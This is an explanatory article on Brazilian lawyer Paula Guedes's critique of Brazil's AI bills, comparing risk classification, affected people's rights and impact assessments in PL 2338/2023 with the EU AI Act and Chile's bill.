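# Paula Guedes on Brazil's AI bill and risk-based AI regulation

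## Paula Guedes and the criticism of PL 21/2020

Paula Guedes Fernandes da Silva is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher who works on AI regulation. Her writing on Brazil follows two bills (*projetos de lei*, or PLs) in the National Congress. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed PL 21/2020 in September 2021. PL 2338/2023 started in the Senate in May 2023, and the Senate approved it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber. Guedes criticised PL 21/2020 as a set of principles with too little legal force, and her work on the later bill starts from that criticism.

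According to the biographical note in Bioni, Garrote and Guedes's *Temas centrais na Regulação de IA* (2023), Guedes was then a doctoral candidate in law and AI at the Universidade Católica Portuguesa in Porto, where she had taken a master's degree in international and European law. She was also a researcher at Data Privacy Brasil, a civil society organisation that works on data protection and digital rights. The official transcript of a Senate hearing on 3 December 2024, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), records her as the representative of Coalizão Direitos na Rede (the Coalition), a collective of Brazilian digital rights organisations. A letter of 7 August 2025, which accompanied the Coalition's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA, contribuições sobre o rol de direitos* (2025), names her as consultant and one of two focal points of its AI working group. Data Privacy Brasil is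 among the 53 member organisations on that letter. Her views therefore overlap a good deal with those of her colleagues and the Coalition, and only some of the relevant texts carry her name alone.

### Four terms

Bioni and colleagues define soft law as rules of conduct that have normative content but no formal binding force, though they may still change what people and institutions do. The OECD's AI principles are an example, since a company can ignore them without breaking any law even if its government has endorsed them.

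Risk-based regulation imposes heavier duties the riskier an AI system is in its context of use. A spam filter would carry few duties and a system that helps diagnose disease would carry many. Rights-based regulation gives enforceable rights to the people an AI system affects, and some of those rights apply whatever the system's risk level. A law can combine the two approaches. The difference matters most for someone harmed by a system that the law ranks as low-risk, who may have no claim under a purely risk-based law.

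Algorithmic discrimination happens when an automated system puts people at a disadvantage because of race, sex or a similar trait, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, police may use cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. If the software makes more mistakes with Black faces, the police will stop more innocent Black people. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) described this problem in a submission to the Senate, and added that biometric data from such systems goes into statistical tools, which can then direct more surveillance at the same groups. The Coalition wanted Brazil to ban facial recognition in public spaces, along with predictive policing, which it said relied on opaque and racist data and had no proven benefit for public safety.

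### What PL 21/2020 contained, and what the Chamber removed

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 in February 2020. Data Privacy Brasil (2021) reproduced the original articles in a technical note, alongside its proposed amendments. Much of the bill listed values. Article 4 named technological development, free enterprise and competition alongside human rights, equality and privacy as the foundations of AI use in Brazil, and article 5 set objectives such as competitiveness, better public services and lower inequality.

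Articles 7 to 9 went further. People with an interest in an AI system had the right to know which institution was responsible for it and to get clear information, within the limits of trade secrecy, about the criteria and procedures that affected them adversely. They could also ask how the system used their sensitive data, and could go to court individually or collectively. Developers and operators had to assess a system's objectives, benefits and risks before deploying it, and whoever set the system up had to shut it down if human control was no longer possible. Supervision was weaker. Under article 13, public authorities could request the publication of impact reports and recommend standards and good practices.

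In July 2021 the Chamber voted to treat the bill as urgent, which allows the full house to vote before the committees finish. On 29 September it passed a substitute text by the rapporteur, Luiza Canziani. In her chapter "Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil", in the collection *Para além da proteção de dados* by Bentes, Bioni and colleagues (2023), Guedes writes that the substitute relied even more on principles than the original. It left regulation to individual sectors, with a high degree of self-regulation by companies, and dropped the list of rights and duties. The Chamber deleted the rights in article 7 within weeks of Data Privacy Brasil asking for no change to them.

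The approved text mentioned risk-based management, but Guedes criticized it for lacking a procedure that specified who assesses the risk, when, by what method, and with what effect on the system's use. The text also had no developed rules for an impact report and no precautionary principle. Under that principle, a threat of serious harm to rights calls for more safeguards, or in grave cases for not using the system, even if the harm is uncertain.

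The substitute also added a guideline, quoted by Coalizão Direitos na Rede in its 2022 submission, that made fault the basis of liability for AI developers and operators unless other legislation said otherwise. Future liability rules were to consider how those companies could show compliance through reasonable efforts in line with international standards and best market practice. The Coalition supported two other additions. It wanted to keep the clauses on fair competition, and to keep and widen a copyright exception that let developers train AI systems on protected texts and databases.

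### Why principles were not enough

Guedes and the lawyer Marina Garrote published their article against the principles-based approach in the journal *poliTICS* in September 2022. Its title translates as "The insufficiency of ethical principles for regulating artificial intelligence: anti-racism and anti-discrimination as vectors of AI regulation in Brazil". A year later, they and Bruno Bioni, a founding director of Data Privacy Brasil, cited the article when they wrote that the text passed by the Chamber lacked normative density, effective governance tools and any direction for specific risks, and that it would have left Brazil out of step with regulation abroad.

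Guedes begins her chapter with the harms AI can cause. It can perpetuate discriminatory bias, make mass surveillance easier, help disinformation spread and reduce personal autonomy. Governments and international bodies responded first with ethical principles and then with national strategies. Neither was binding, and over time it became clear that they could not by themselves secure a balance between fundamental rights and economic development. Guedes relies here on Brent Mittelstadt's 2019 paper "Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI". Lawmakers then turned to binding rules, including the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for what became the EU AI Act.

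PL 21/2020 would have been binding as a statute, but the argument is that a statute made up of principles keeps most of the weakness of soft law. Data Privacy Brasil explained why with a distinction from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, for whom a principle is a command to realise something as far as the legal and factual circumstances allow, so it can be satisfied to a greater or lesser degree. Unless somebody supervises the companies and can compel them, each company in effect decides for itself how much fairness or transparency the circumstances allow. IRIS, a research institute on internet and society, wrote in *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022) that the bill's provisions on non-discrimination had little normative force and did not spell out the consequences of a breach. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening program could have pointed to the principle, but the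 bill did not specify what the employer would then owe.

Brazil's constitution and its criminal law on racism would still have applied, but an applicant who doesn't know that a program did the screening, or how it ranked people, will struggle to use them. Critics therefore called for governance tools. Data Privacy Brasil proposed an impact report before the deployment of any high-risk system, which the affected people would help write, and a council from several sectors of society to support enforcement.

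Coalizão Direitos na Rede explained why anti-racism in particular should guide the law in a collective text in June 2022, three months before the *poliTICS* article. It argued that AI systems learn from data skewed by structural racism, so a system that reproduces past patterns will also reproduce racial inequality. Brazil had also taken on a legal duty in January 2022, when it promulgated the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has constitutional status there. The Coalition therefore concluded that the law should require AI to be actively anti-racist and make anti-racism a legal criterion of validity for funding, developing and using it. Developers and operators would have to look for racist bias and eliminate it, as well as refrain from intentional discrimination.

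Others in the Brazilian debate made similar arguments. Rafael Zanatta, also a director of Data Privacy Brasil, warned in a co-written article of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to avoid real constraint, and called for strong duties that apply before a system goes into use. Desvelar, a Brazilian initiative that collects cases of algorithmic discrimination, told the Senate that poverty, inequality and police violence were reasons for Brazil to adopt stricter rules than the European Union's.

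If abstract principles do not change what companies do, it isn't obvious that adding anti-racism as another principle will, even if it is a better one. The Coalition partly admits this. It says that people who write and review code cannot apply an abstract legal norm directly in their daily work, and it turns to impact reports to fill the gap. Those reports help only if a regulator or a court can act on what they reveal. The case for anti-racism as a guide to regulation therefore depends on the case for enforceable duties, and would be fairly weak without it.

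### The case for a lighter law

Supporters of PL 21/2020 argued mainly that it would promote innovation and development. The original article 3 required anyone interpreting the law to consider AI's importance for innovation, competitiveness, economic growth and human development. In his justification for the bill, Bismarck argued that legislation was urgent because AI was spreading so fast. On this view, Brazil needed a common legal framework soon and could leave the details to sector regulators and the companies that knew the technology.

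Data Privacy Brasil, one of the bill's critics, made the most careful defence of principles. It conceded that nobody can fully explain how some AI systems reach their results, and that strict command-and-control regulation, in which the state defines what is allowed and punishes the rest, had proved insufficient in the past. It argued that principles can guide companies and give citizens something to appeal to until institutions are mature enough for more specific duties. The organisation wanted a mixture of principles and firm rules.

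That concession favours the Chamber's text only if the text was a first step, which is hard to see because the Chamber removed the list of rights and duties in the 2020 version. A general law also doesn't prevent sector rules. Bioni and colleagues argue that it gives sector rules common foundations, and that sector rules alone cannot deal with harms that span the whole economy.

The critics' reply on innovation is more uneven. Data Privacy Brasil claimed that real innovation improves life for everyone involved, but this settles the matter by definition and doesn't address a start-up's compliance costs. Risk-based regulation offers a better answer because it reserves the heavy duties for the systems most likely to do harm. It remains unclear how much those duties would cost the firms that build such systems, and neither side gave figures in this debate.

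The lighter law looks least neutral in its liability rule. If several companies use pricing software and the programs arrive at the same high price, the managers can say they neither ordered this nor knew about it. Coalizão Direitos na Rede used this kind of case to show how a fault requirement could let companies shift responsibility onto automated decisions. It also warned that a badly drafted AI law could weaken existing consumer protection, because an AI system may count as a product under the Consumer Defence Code. The approved text's exception for other legislation weakens this second warning, since courts could have read it as preserving the code. But they could also have read it more narrowly, and consumers would have had to go to court to find out.

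Some academic work outside the campaign supports a similar view of ethics. In *Ethics Regulation and the Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, Guilherme Pereira Pinheiro examined the merits and setbacks of ethical regulation and concluded that ethics is insufficient as the only instrument for governing AI.

### The complaint about haste, and the commission of jurists

The critics objected to the procedure as much as to the text. On 23 September 2021, six days before the vote, the Coalition published a statement titled "Inteligência Artificial não pode ser regulada a toque de caixa" (AI cannot be regulated in a rush). On 7 December, when the bill was in the Senate, it published another, titled "Brasil não está pronto para regular inteligência artificial" (Brazil is not ready to regulate AI). Guedes's chapter compares the process with those behind Brazil's internet rights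 law of 2014, the Marco Civil da Internet, and its data protection law of 2018, each of which went through at least two public consultations. Bioni said in a November 2021 podcast that the Chamber had held hearings, but that a public consultation would have reached people nobody had invited to speak.

Guedes says that Brazil was late to the regulatory debate and also not ready to regulate. She reconciles these claims by arguing, following the lawyer Marcela Mattiuzzo, that regulation was desirable but needed more technical rigour and more public discussion. Critics of any bill can complain that it is moving too fast. *A regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil deve levar em conta* (2023), an open letter from the Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial, a group of business associations and think tanks, objected to the accelerated passage of PL 2338/2023,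 the bill that Guedes preferred. The specific objection in 2021 to missing consultations is stronger than the one about speed.

The Senate took that part of the criticism seriously. In February 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of 18 jurists to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two other bills, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Bioni, who wrote the 2023 study with two co-authors, was a member of the commission and so had helped to draft the text that the study assesses most favourably.

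Guedes called the commission's creation a victory because it opened the subject to debate by specialists and the public. She also welcomed a better balance of race and gender among the invited speakers, but said the struggle for that balance was still in its early stages. IRIS's *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil* (2024) notes that the commission's own 18 members included no Afro-descendant Brazilians, although Afro-descendants are the largest part of the population. Anti-discrimination groups had to make their case through hearings and written submissions.

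The Senate had planned for the commission to work for about 120 days, but it took 240. The commission heard more than 90 people in public hearings, held international seminars and ran a consultation open to any person or organisation. In December 2022 it delivered a report of more than 900 pages with a draft law of 45 articles. According to the explanatory memorandum, the draft aimed to reconcile a risk-based approach with a rights-based model of regulation. Pacheco introduced it in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023.

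## How the bill classifies risk, and how it compares with the EU AI Act

In November 2023, six months after Pacheco introduced PL 2338/2023, Bioni and colleagues published a comparison of the bill with AI laws and proposals elsewhere. They wanted to know how far the Brazilian proposals agreed with foreign ones and where Brazil needed its own rules. Most of the texts took a risk-based approach, and PL 2338/2023 was the only Brazilian bill with a procedure for applying it. Two competing bills, PL 759/2023 and PL 5051/2019, did not contain the word "risk".

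The study analysed more than 20 sources, according to *Key Themes in AI Regulation*, Data Privacy Brasil's English summary. The Brazilian sources were five AI bills, the data protection law and a draft law on personal data in policing. The foreign ones ranged from New York City's law on bias audits for automated hiring tools to the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The study's three themes are risk-based regulation, algorithmic impact assessments (studies of a system's likely effects on people's rights) and generative AI. The authors chose the first two because a law needs both of them to balance risk against rights, and the third because it had raised the most doubts about how to regulate.

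Garrote helped design the research and worked on its content in May and June 2023, mainly on the risk theme. The risk findings are therefore the joint work of three people, and the study does not distinguish Guedes's contribution from the others'.

All the foreign texts except Chile's bill came from the global North or international organisations. The authors chose them partly because the Brazilian media covered them most. The EU AI Act was still under negotiation, so they compared the European Parliament's version with that of the Council, which represents the member states. Some of the texts cover AI in general, and others cover only automated decisions.

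### The categories in the May 2023 text

Bioni and colleagues treat risk as a tool for making decisions, used to forecast what may happen and choose between options accordingly. In the quantitative tradition of US administrative law, regulators multiply the probability of a harm by its severity and ask whether the benefits justify the expected harm. Bioni and colleagues think risk also involves value judgements and depends on context. A program that sorts documents by keyword is harmless in a library catalogue, but people can miss out on jobs if an employer runs it on CVs.

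Article 13 of the May 2023 text required the supplier to make a preliminary assessment of every AI system's risk level before putting it on the market or into service, and to keep a record of the assessment even if the risk was not high. The regulator could later reclassify the system.

The supplier then had to check whether the use was banned as an excessive risk. Article 14 prohibited subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, and systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people. It also prohibited public authorities from using illegitimate or disproportionate scoring of people's social behaviour to decide their access to goods, services and public policies. The study's example of social scoring is the Chinese city of Rongcheng, where each resident started with 1,000 points, lost 50 for spreading malicious information and gained 40 for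 winning a national sports or cultural competition. Article 15 restricted remote biometric identification by the police. The authors justify outright bans with the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero's argument that if a grave harm can't be calculated in advance, an impact assessment can't manage it, and precaution is the only safeguard left.

Article 17 listed the high-risk uses, among them critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit, health care and migration control. Suppliers and operators of these systems had to document them, test their reliability, make their results explainable and carry out an impact assessment. Everything else fell into a residual category that the bill did not name. Systems in that category were subject only to the general duties in article 19, which also applied to high-risk systems and included transparency, data management that prevents discriminatory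 bias, and security from the design stage.

The regulator could extend the high-risk list using criteria in article 18, which included the number of people affected, the potential for discrimination, the difficulty of reversing the harm and the system's opacity. Before extending the list, the regulator had to consult the public and the sector's own regulator, and analyse the effects of the change.

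Bioni and colleagues argue that labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" need minimum criteria for deciding which systems belong under each, or companies cannot know how their systems will be classified. The bill only partly met this demand because, as they acknowledge, it listed examples instead of defining its categories, though it included criteria for updating the lists. Canada's directive on automated government decisions comes closer to defining its categories. Its four levels depend on how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, and officials determine the level by answering 48 questions about risks and 33 about mitigation. A list is easier for companies to apply, but a questionnaire works better for uses that legislators did not anticipate.

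### What the Senate changed

The Senate approved a revised text on 10 December 2024, after senators proposed almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *senado aprova pl da inteligencia artificial* (2024). The Chamber was still discussing it in October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

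The Senate kept the categories but weakened the first step, the preliminary assessment. Under the new article 12, a company "may" carry one out. This counts as good practice and can earn the company benefits such as priority in conformity procedures. Sector regulators can simplify or waive the assessment. A company that skips it must still meet the high-risk duties if its system is on the list, but it may not realise this, and the regulator will have no record to check.

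The list of bans grew and now covers autonomous weapons, tools for producing child sexual abuse material, and systems that assess from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime. The 2023 text treated that last use as high-risk. The Senate's high-risk list still includes systems that administrative authorities use to predict offences by profiling individuals, which is hard to reconcile with the new ban. Several bans apply only to systems built "with the purpose of" doing the prohibited thing, and the ban on real-time biometric identification has broad exceptions for policing.

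Two uses are missing from the Senate's high-risk list: credit scoring and the large-scale recommendation of content on internet platforms.

### A hiring tool and a credit score

Suppose one company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and another sells software that scores people who apply for loans. They fall into these categories:

| Legal text | Ranking job applicants | Scoring credit |
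|---|---|---|
| PL 2338/2023, May 2023 | High risk (article 17, III) | High risk (article 17, V) |
| PL 2338/2023, December 2024 | High risk (article 14, III) | Not on the high-risk list |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | High risk (Annex III, point 4) | High risk (Annex III, point 5), except for detecting fraud |

Under the May 2023 text, each of the two companies had to classify its product, document and test it, make its results explainable and produce an impact assessment.

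Under the Senate's version, the hiring company keeps most of its duties, although the text now divides responsibility between the system's developer and the employer that uses it. The credit company owes only the general duties unless the regulator adds its product to the high-risk list. The ban on social scoring does not apply to it, because that ban covers only public authorities. Someone refused a loan could still request a review under Brazil's data protection law, which covers fully automated decisions about people's credit profiles. That review would come only after the refusal, whereas the high-risk duties would require the company to look for bias beforehand.

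The EU AI Act puts both companies in the high-risk category. Each must run a risk management system, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, design for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. Before selling its system, each company must itself check that the system complies with the Act and register it in an EU database. The Act exempts some tools that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but never those that profile people, so software that ranks applicants on their personal characteristics would not be exempt.

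Under the EU AI Act, a lender that uses a credit score must assess its effects on fundamental rights, but an ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool does not have to. On this point, European law is stricter about credit than about hiring, the reverse of the Brazilian Senate's choice.

Under the 2024 Act, these high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The proposal kept both uses in the high-risk category, but the argument for aligning Brazil's rules with Europe's has to take account of the proposed delay.

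### The Coalition's proposals of August 2025

In August 2025, the Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede) responded to the Senate's text with a paper on risk classification addressed to the Chamber's AI committee. The paper is part of the Coalition's series *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*. Guedes was then the Coalition's AI consultant, but the paper is a collective position and doesn't name individual authors.

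The Coalition wanted the preliminary assessment to be compulsory again, with a simpler version or a waiver for small companies and start-ups. It argued that a compulsory assessment would not affect innovation at all, because article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. But a company must still pay for the assessment before it can start selling, so the proposed waiver is a better answer to concerns about innovation. The Coalition opposed relaxing the duties for high-risk products themselves, however small the company, warning that large groups could then leave risky development to small firms and buy them afterwards.

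The Coalition also asked the Chamber to put credit scoring and recommendation systems back on the high-risk list. On credit scoring, it cited studies showing a high risk of unfair discrimination and pointed out that people often need credit to exercise other rights. It said the list should stay open so that sector regulators could update it for their own markets while a central authority kept the rules consistent.

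The Coalition's proposals on bans went further. It renewed its 2022 call for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, with no exceptions for policing. It also asked the Chamber to move crime prediction by profiling and most emotion recognition from high risk to excessive risk. It argued that facial features do not reliably reveal what a person feels, and compared emotion recognition to the work of Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century criminologist who claimed he could identify criminals from their bodies.

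The Coalition also objected to the words "with the purpose of". Intent is hard to prove, and a developer could offer a tool capable of producing child abuse images as long as it had not built the tool for that. The Senate's text partly addresses this, because the same article requires developers to take measures against prohibited uses of their systems. But if a system causes the harm anyway, the wording leaves room to dispute whether the ban applied to it.

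### Public scrutiny of risk

Whoever draws up these lists decides which harms society will accept. Bioni and colleagues worry that risk-based regulation can leave that decision to technical experts and the companies themselves. They prefer what the legal scholar Margot Kaminski calls democratic oversight, and they see Brazilian environmental law as a model. Under that law, civil society representatives sit on councils that can issue rules, and the public can speak at hearings on environmental impact studies.

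The May 2023 bill had some of this, including public consultation before changes to the high-risk list and a public database of high-risk systems. But the authors criticised it for lacking a chapter setting out a programme for public participation, and for leaving collective interests such as work and the environment out of its risk criteria.

The argument is stronger for some decisions than for others. Public hearings are much better suited to deciding whether a hiring tool's known error rate is acceptable when the errors fall mostly on one group than to measuring that rate, which requires testing. Hearings also favour organised groups with time to attend, and the study offers little guidance on how to correct for that.

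### Compatibility with Europe and Chile

In *Temas centrais na regulação de inteligência artificial*, Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023) want Brazil's law to be interoperable with foreign ones, with enough shared concepts for the laws to work together. They also warn against an uncritical "legal transplant". In the study's short summary, they call for regulation that emancipates Brazil rather than colonising it again. They think PL 2338/2023 does this because it uses concepts of discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, gives vulnerable groups a role in assessing risks, and sets special rules for the public sector.

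Most of those features concern rights and participation. The risk scheme is very close to the European one. Both ban some practices, keep an adjustable list of high-risk systems and regulate the rest lightly, but they differ in what they put in each tier. By the study's count, the European Parliament's version banned eight practices, while the Council's version, Brazil's bill and Chile's bill each banned four. The EU AI Act as adopted also banned eight, and its ban on social scoring covers private companies as well as governments.

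Chile's bill, introduced in April 2023, also took its risk categories from the European proposal, but it required a national AI commission to authorise a system before anyone could use it, whereas Brazil's bill let suppliers classify their own products. High-risk systems needed plans for managing risk, input data and quality. For the rest, companies had to tell people that they were dealing with AI and report serious incidents.

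The study is less reliable on how open Chile's scheme would be to public scrutiny. Its table rates each text on four approaches to regulating risk, and three of the four entries for Chile repeat the Brazilian entries word for word, including the chapter and article numbers. This looks like an editing mistake, so the high rating for public participation in Chile deserves little weight.

Chile has since become a test of whether the European model will last in the region. In August 2026 the government of José Antonio Kast announced that it would replace the AI bill it had inherited from the previous administration. According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called that bill "incongruent" and looked instead to the United States and Singapore, which put more emphasis on investment. Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman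 con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) reported experts' warnings that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

Chile's government had not submitted its replacement bill when a Senate committee voted late in 2026, so the committee unanimously approved the existing bill in principle. That bill has four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. It imposes stricter duties on AI in employment, education, health and public order, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*. The committee provisionally set a 4 December deadline for amendments and expected the government's proposal by then. Brazil could therefore pass a law that resembles Europe's while Chile, its closest regional counterpart in the study, moves away from the European model.

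### General-purpose AI

Classifying risk by context of use is difficult when a system has no fixed use. The same language model can draft a recipe, rank job applicants or advise a patient, and its developer may not know which of these a customer intends. Risk classification therefore works better for a company selling a finished hiring tool than for the company that supplies the model inside it.

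Bioni and colleagues argue that existing proposals can regulate such models. They suggest that developers should assess both known and reasonably foreseeable risks, an approach they find in both the May 2023 text and the European Parliament's version. The Brazilian text required suppliers of general-purpose systems to include the intended purposes in their preliminary assessment. They also want the law to divide duties more clearly along the supply chain. In the hiring example, the developer would have to document the model's known weaknesses, while the company selling the tool would test how it treated actual applicants.

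These remedies help with foreseeable uses, but a developer still cannot assess every product that customers might build. Legislators later added duties for developers that apply to the models themselves. The Parliament's June 2023 version already had separate obligations for developers of foundation models, whatever the risk of a particular use. The adopted Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones, which it treats as a possible "systemic risk". The Senate's 2024 text also has a section on general-purpose and generative AI and refers to systemic risk. The study was right that a risk-based law could cover these models, but only because legislators stopped judging risk by the context of use alone.

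### The objection about innovation

Critics of these laws claim that regulation will hold back technological development. Companies must pay for documentation and testing before they earn anything from a product, and large firms can absorb that cost more easily than small ones. If a neighbouring country has looser requirements, investment may go there. Chile's government had a similar concern when it turned away from the European model.

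Bioni and colleagues call this a false trade-off, because the proposals are meant to permit responsible innovation. The graduated duties are a more useful reply, since most systems do not have to meet all of them. The bill also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

This answer is good for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't do much for a start-up whose only product is hiring software, since everything it sells is high-risk. It also depends on a high-risk list that is short enough to be proportionate but complete enough to include the serious cases. The Senate reduced lenders' obligations by taking credit scoring off the list, without showing that their systems had become less risky.

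## Rights of affected people and protection against discrimination

When the Senate took credit scoring off the high-risk list, it reduced borrowers' protections as well as lenders' duties. Under the December 2024 text, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision only if the system is high-risk. The May 2023 text gave that right to anyone affected by an AI system.

Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023) write in *Temas centrais de regulação de IA* that regulation by risk is difficult to reconcile with regulation by rights. They argue that risk classes should reinforce rights and never deprive them of substance. Some rights should apply at every risk level, and a high-risk classification should add further rights. They thought the bill's May 2023 text did this, because it gave rights their own chapter, paired them with duties, and applied several of them regardless of risk.

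They also treat the order of a law's chapters as evidence of its priorities, and prefer laws that list rights before risk categories. The order is weak evidence, because the December 2024 text still puts rights in articles 5 to 11, before the risk provisions that start in article 12, yet it gives fewer rights to people affected by ordinary systems.

### The rights in the two versions

The table's May 2023 wording is based on a technical note that Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) wrote for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, and its later wording is based on the Coalition's August 2025 paper on rights.

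| Right | What it lets a person do | May 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Find out that an AI system is involved | Any system | Any system, except those used only for cybersecurity and cyberdefence |
| Privacy | Use the protections of data protection law | Any system | Any system |
| Non-discrimination | Demand the correction of discriminatory bias | Any system | Any system, if the discrimination is unlawful or abusive |
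| Explanation | Ask why the system reached its result | Any system | High-risk systems |
| Contesting a decision | Challenge the result | Any system, if the result has legal or significant effects | High-risk systems |
| Human involvement | Have a person take part in the decision or review it | Any system, depending on context and the state of the art | High-risk systems, with similar conditions |

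The May 2023 version of Brazil's AI bill let people contest decisions that significantly affected them, such as a refused loan, regardless of how the system was classified. The December 2024 version makes this right depend on the system's class, so a person refused a loan has to rely on data protection law instead.

The later text also narrowed the right to information. Article 7 of the May 2023 text entitled people to know what kinds of decisions a system made, who operated it, what part humans played and which categories of personal data it used. The later text guarantees only that people receive accessible information about their interactions with AI, including the fact that they are automated. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants this information to cover the system's capabilities and limitations as well, and wants people to have a right to refuse the use of their data for training.

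### One refused benefit

The May 2023 text listed automated eligibility checks for social assistance as high-risk, and the Senate kept them on its list. An example would be a public agency's program that rejects a woman's application for a payment because it finds no proof of address.

Under the May 2023 text, the agency had to consult the public and hold a hearing before using the program. The applicant could learn that a program was involved and ask why it had rejected her. She could contest the refusal and ask for a human review, which article 21 required public bodies to make easy to obtain. If the agency did not resolve her complaint in time, she could petition the AI regulator.

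Article 7 gave people a right to information before they contracted or used a system. This left a gap, because here the agency uses the system and the applicant is only affected by it. Azevedo and colleagues proposed extending the right to anyone whose personal data a system processes. They also warned that an agency could bury the useful facts in so much information that nobody would read it.

Under the December 2024 text, the applicant keeps the rights to explanation, contestation and human review. The explanation must be free and in simple language, but the agency can withhold trade secrets. The time it has to reply depends partly on the system's complexity. She can go to the administrative authority or to court, alone or as part of a collective action.

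She has fewer rights if the harm comes from a system outside the high-risk list. Suppose the agency's chatbot wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify, so she never applies. If the chatbot is not high-risk, she has a right to know that she was talking to a machine, but no right under the bill to an explanation of its answer.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede accepts that rights should vary with risk, but wants the high-risk rights to apply to any system once someone shows danger or harm. This would help the woman with the chatbot, though she may need an explanation before she can show that the system caused her loss. The May 2023 test was easier to meet because it depended on the effects of the decision.

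The Coalition also objects to article 8 of the later text, which waives human oversight of a high-risk system if oversight is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It wants to keep systems without that oversight off the market. That seems right for benefits decisions, where an agency can employ people to check refusals. It is harder to defend for equipment that protects an electricity grid and has to act faster than any person could, and the Coalition's wording makes no exception for such equipment.

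### Direct and indirect discrimination

The applicant may also suspect that the address rule is unfair to people like her. The May 2023 text took its definitions of discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism. They define discrimination, in its basic form, as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference whose purpose or effect is to deny people equal enjoyment of their rights because of characteristics such as race, gender, class or disability. An agency that programmed its software to reject Indigenous applicants would discriminate directly.

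Indirect discrimination happens when an apparently neutral rule, practice or criterion can put members of a particular group at a disadvantage, unless it has a reasonable and legitimate justification. Suppose 20 in every 100 Black applicants and 5 in every 100 white applicants live in informal settlements and have no utility bill in their name. A program that requires a bill will reject Black applicants for this reason four times as often, even though it has no data on race. The agency could defend the rule as a precaution against fraud, but that defence would be weaker if a school record or a home visit could prove the address just as well.

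The applicant would not have to show that anyone meant to exclude her. This matters because an AI system can use a proxy for race, such as a postcode, even if no programmer chose it.

Bioni and colleagues consider these definitions adapted to Brazil because they start from the country's structural inequalities, including racism. The bill's language of rights also connects it to existing laws on racial equality, disability and consumer protection. Bioni and colleagues defend the stricter rules for public bodies on similar grounds, arguing that many Brazilians depend on state assistance, so the poorest have the most to gain or lose when the state automates decisions.

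The European Union's race equality directive of 2000 already used the concept of indirect discrimination. Brazil's contribution was to put the concept in the AI law itself, where a company has to deal with it while designing a product.

The authors still found the bill too defensive. They wanted the state to support open and diverse datasets, ethical AI systems made in Brazil, and public education, as the Marco Civil da Internet does for internet use. This extends the anti-racist argument Guedes and Garrote made in *poliTICS* in 2022 by adding public investment to the restrictions on companies.

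### What an impact assessment should contain

An applicant cannot tell from one refusal whether the address rule disadvantages Black people more than others. An algorithmic impact assessment could reveal this before the agency starts using the program. Guedes co-wrote an article on these assessments for the legal site Migalhas in October 2023.

The May 2023 text required an assessment for every high-risk system, in at least four stages: preparation, identification of risks, mitigation and monitoring. Assessors had to record the likelihood and severity of each harm and the results of tests for discriminatory effects. Bioni and colleagues draw on Alessandro Mantelero, who counts the number of people exposed as part of likelihood and the difficulty of reversing the harm as part of severity. A benefits program that handles millions of applications would score high on exposure, and also on severity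 if families cannot pay their rent while they appeal a denial. The assessment also had to be updated throughout the system's life, at intervals set by the regulator.

The authors want assessments to be public, to involve the people affected, and to cover social and collective rights as well as individual ones.

They rate the bill well on the publication of impact assessments. Article 26 made the conclusions public, including the system's purpose, the measures against risk and the remaining risk, though companies could protect trade secrets. The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act required only a summary, and only from public authorities and very large platforms. A Washington State bill would have gone further for government systems, requiring each report to be published and open to public comment for at least 30 days before approval.

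Participation was less secure, although the bill provided for affected groups to take part and the authors saw this as one of its main strengths. Article 26 required a description of their participation only "if it took place", which suggests that some assessments could go ahead without it. For the benefits program, the agency would learn more from people who have no utility bill than from more testing by the supplier, as long as it asked them before finalizing the rules.

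The authors again find the largest gap in social and collective rights, such as those concerning work and the environment, which UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics covers. For example, an assessment that looks for serious harm to each individual could miss a small pay cut that a delivery company's software imposes on thousands of couriers. The authors also mention badly paid data labelling and illegal mining for the minerals in chips, which harm people who may never use the finished system.

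Azevedo and colleagues proposed a duty to publish figures on energy and water use. They cited a planned Google data centre in Uruguay that would need up to 7.6 million litres of water a day in summer, as much drinking water as 55,000 people use.

Even a complete assessment is weakened because the organisation responsible for a system helps to judge it. Azevedo and colleagues therefore wanted the regulator to audit systems despite trade secrecy, and to accredit outside researchers to examine them. They point out that Twitter users first noticed that the platform's image-cropping software favoured white faces, and that independent researchers then confirmed it. Outside audits would make the assessments much more credible, but the regulator would need money and technical staff to organise them.

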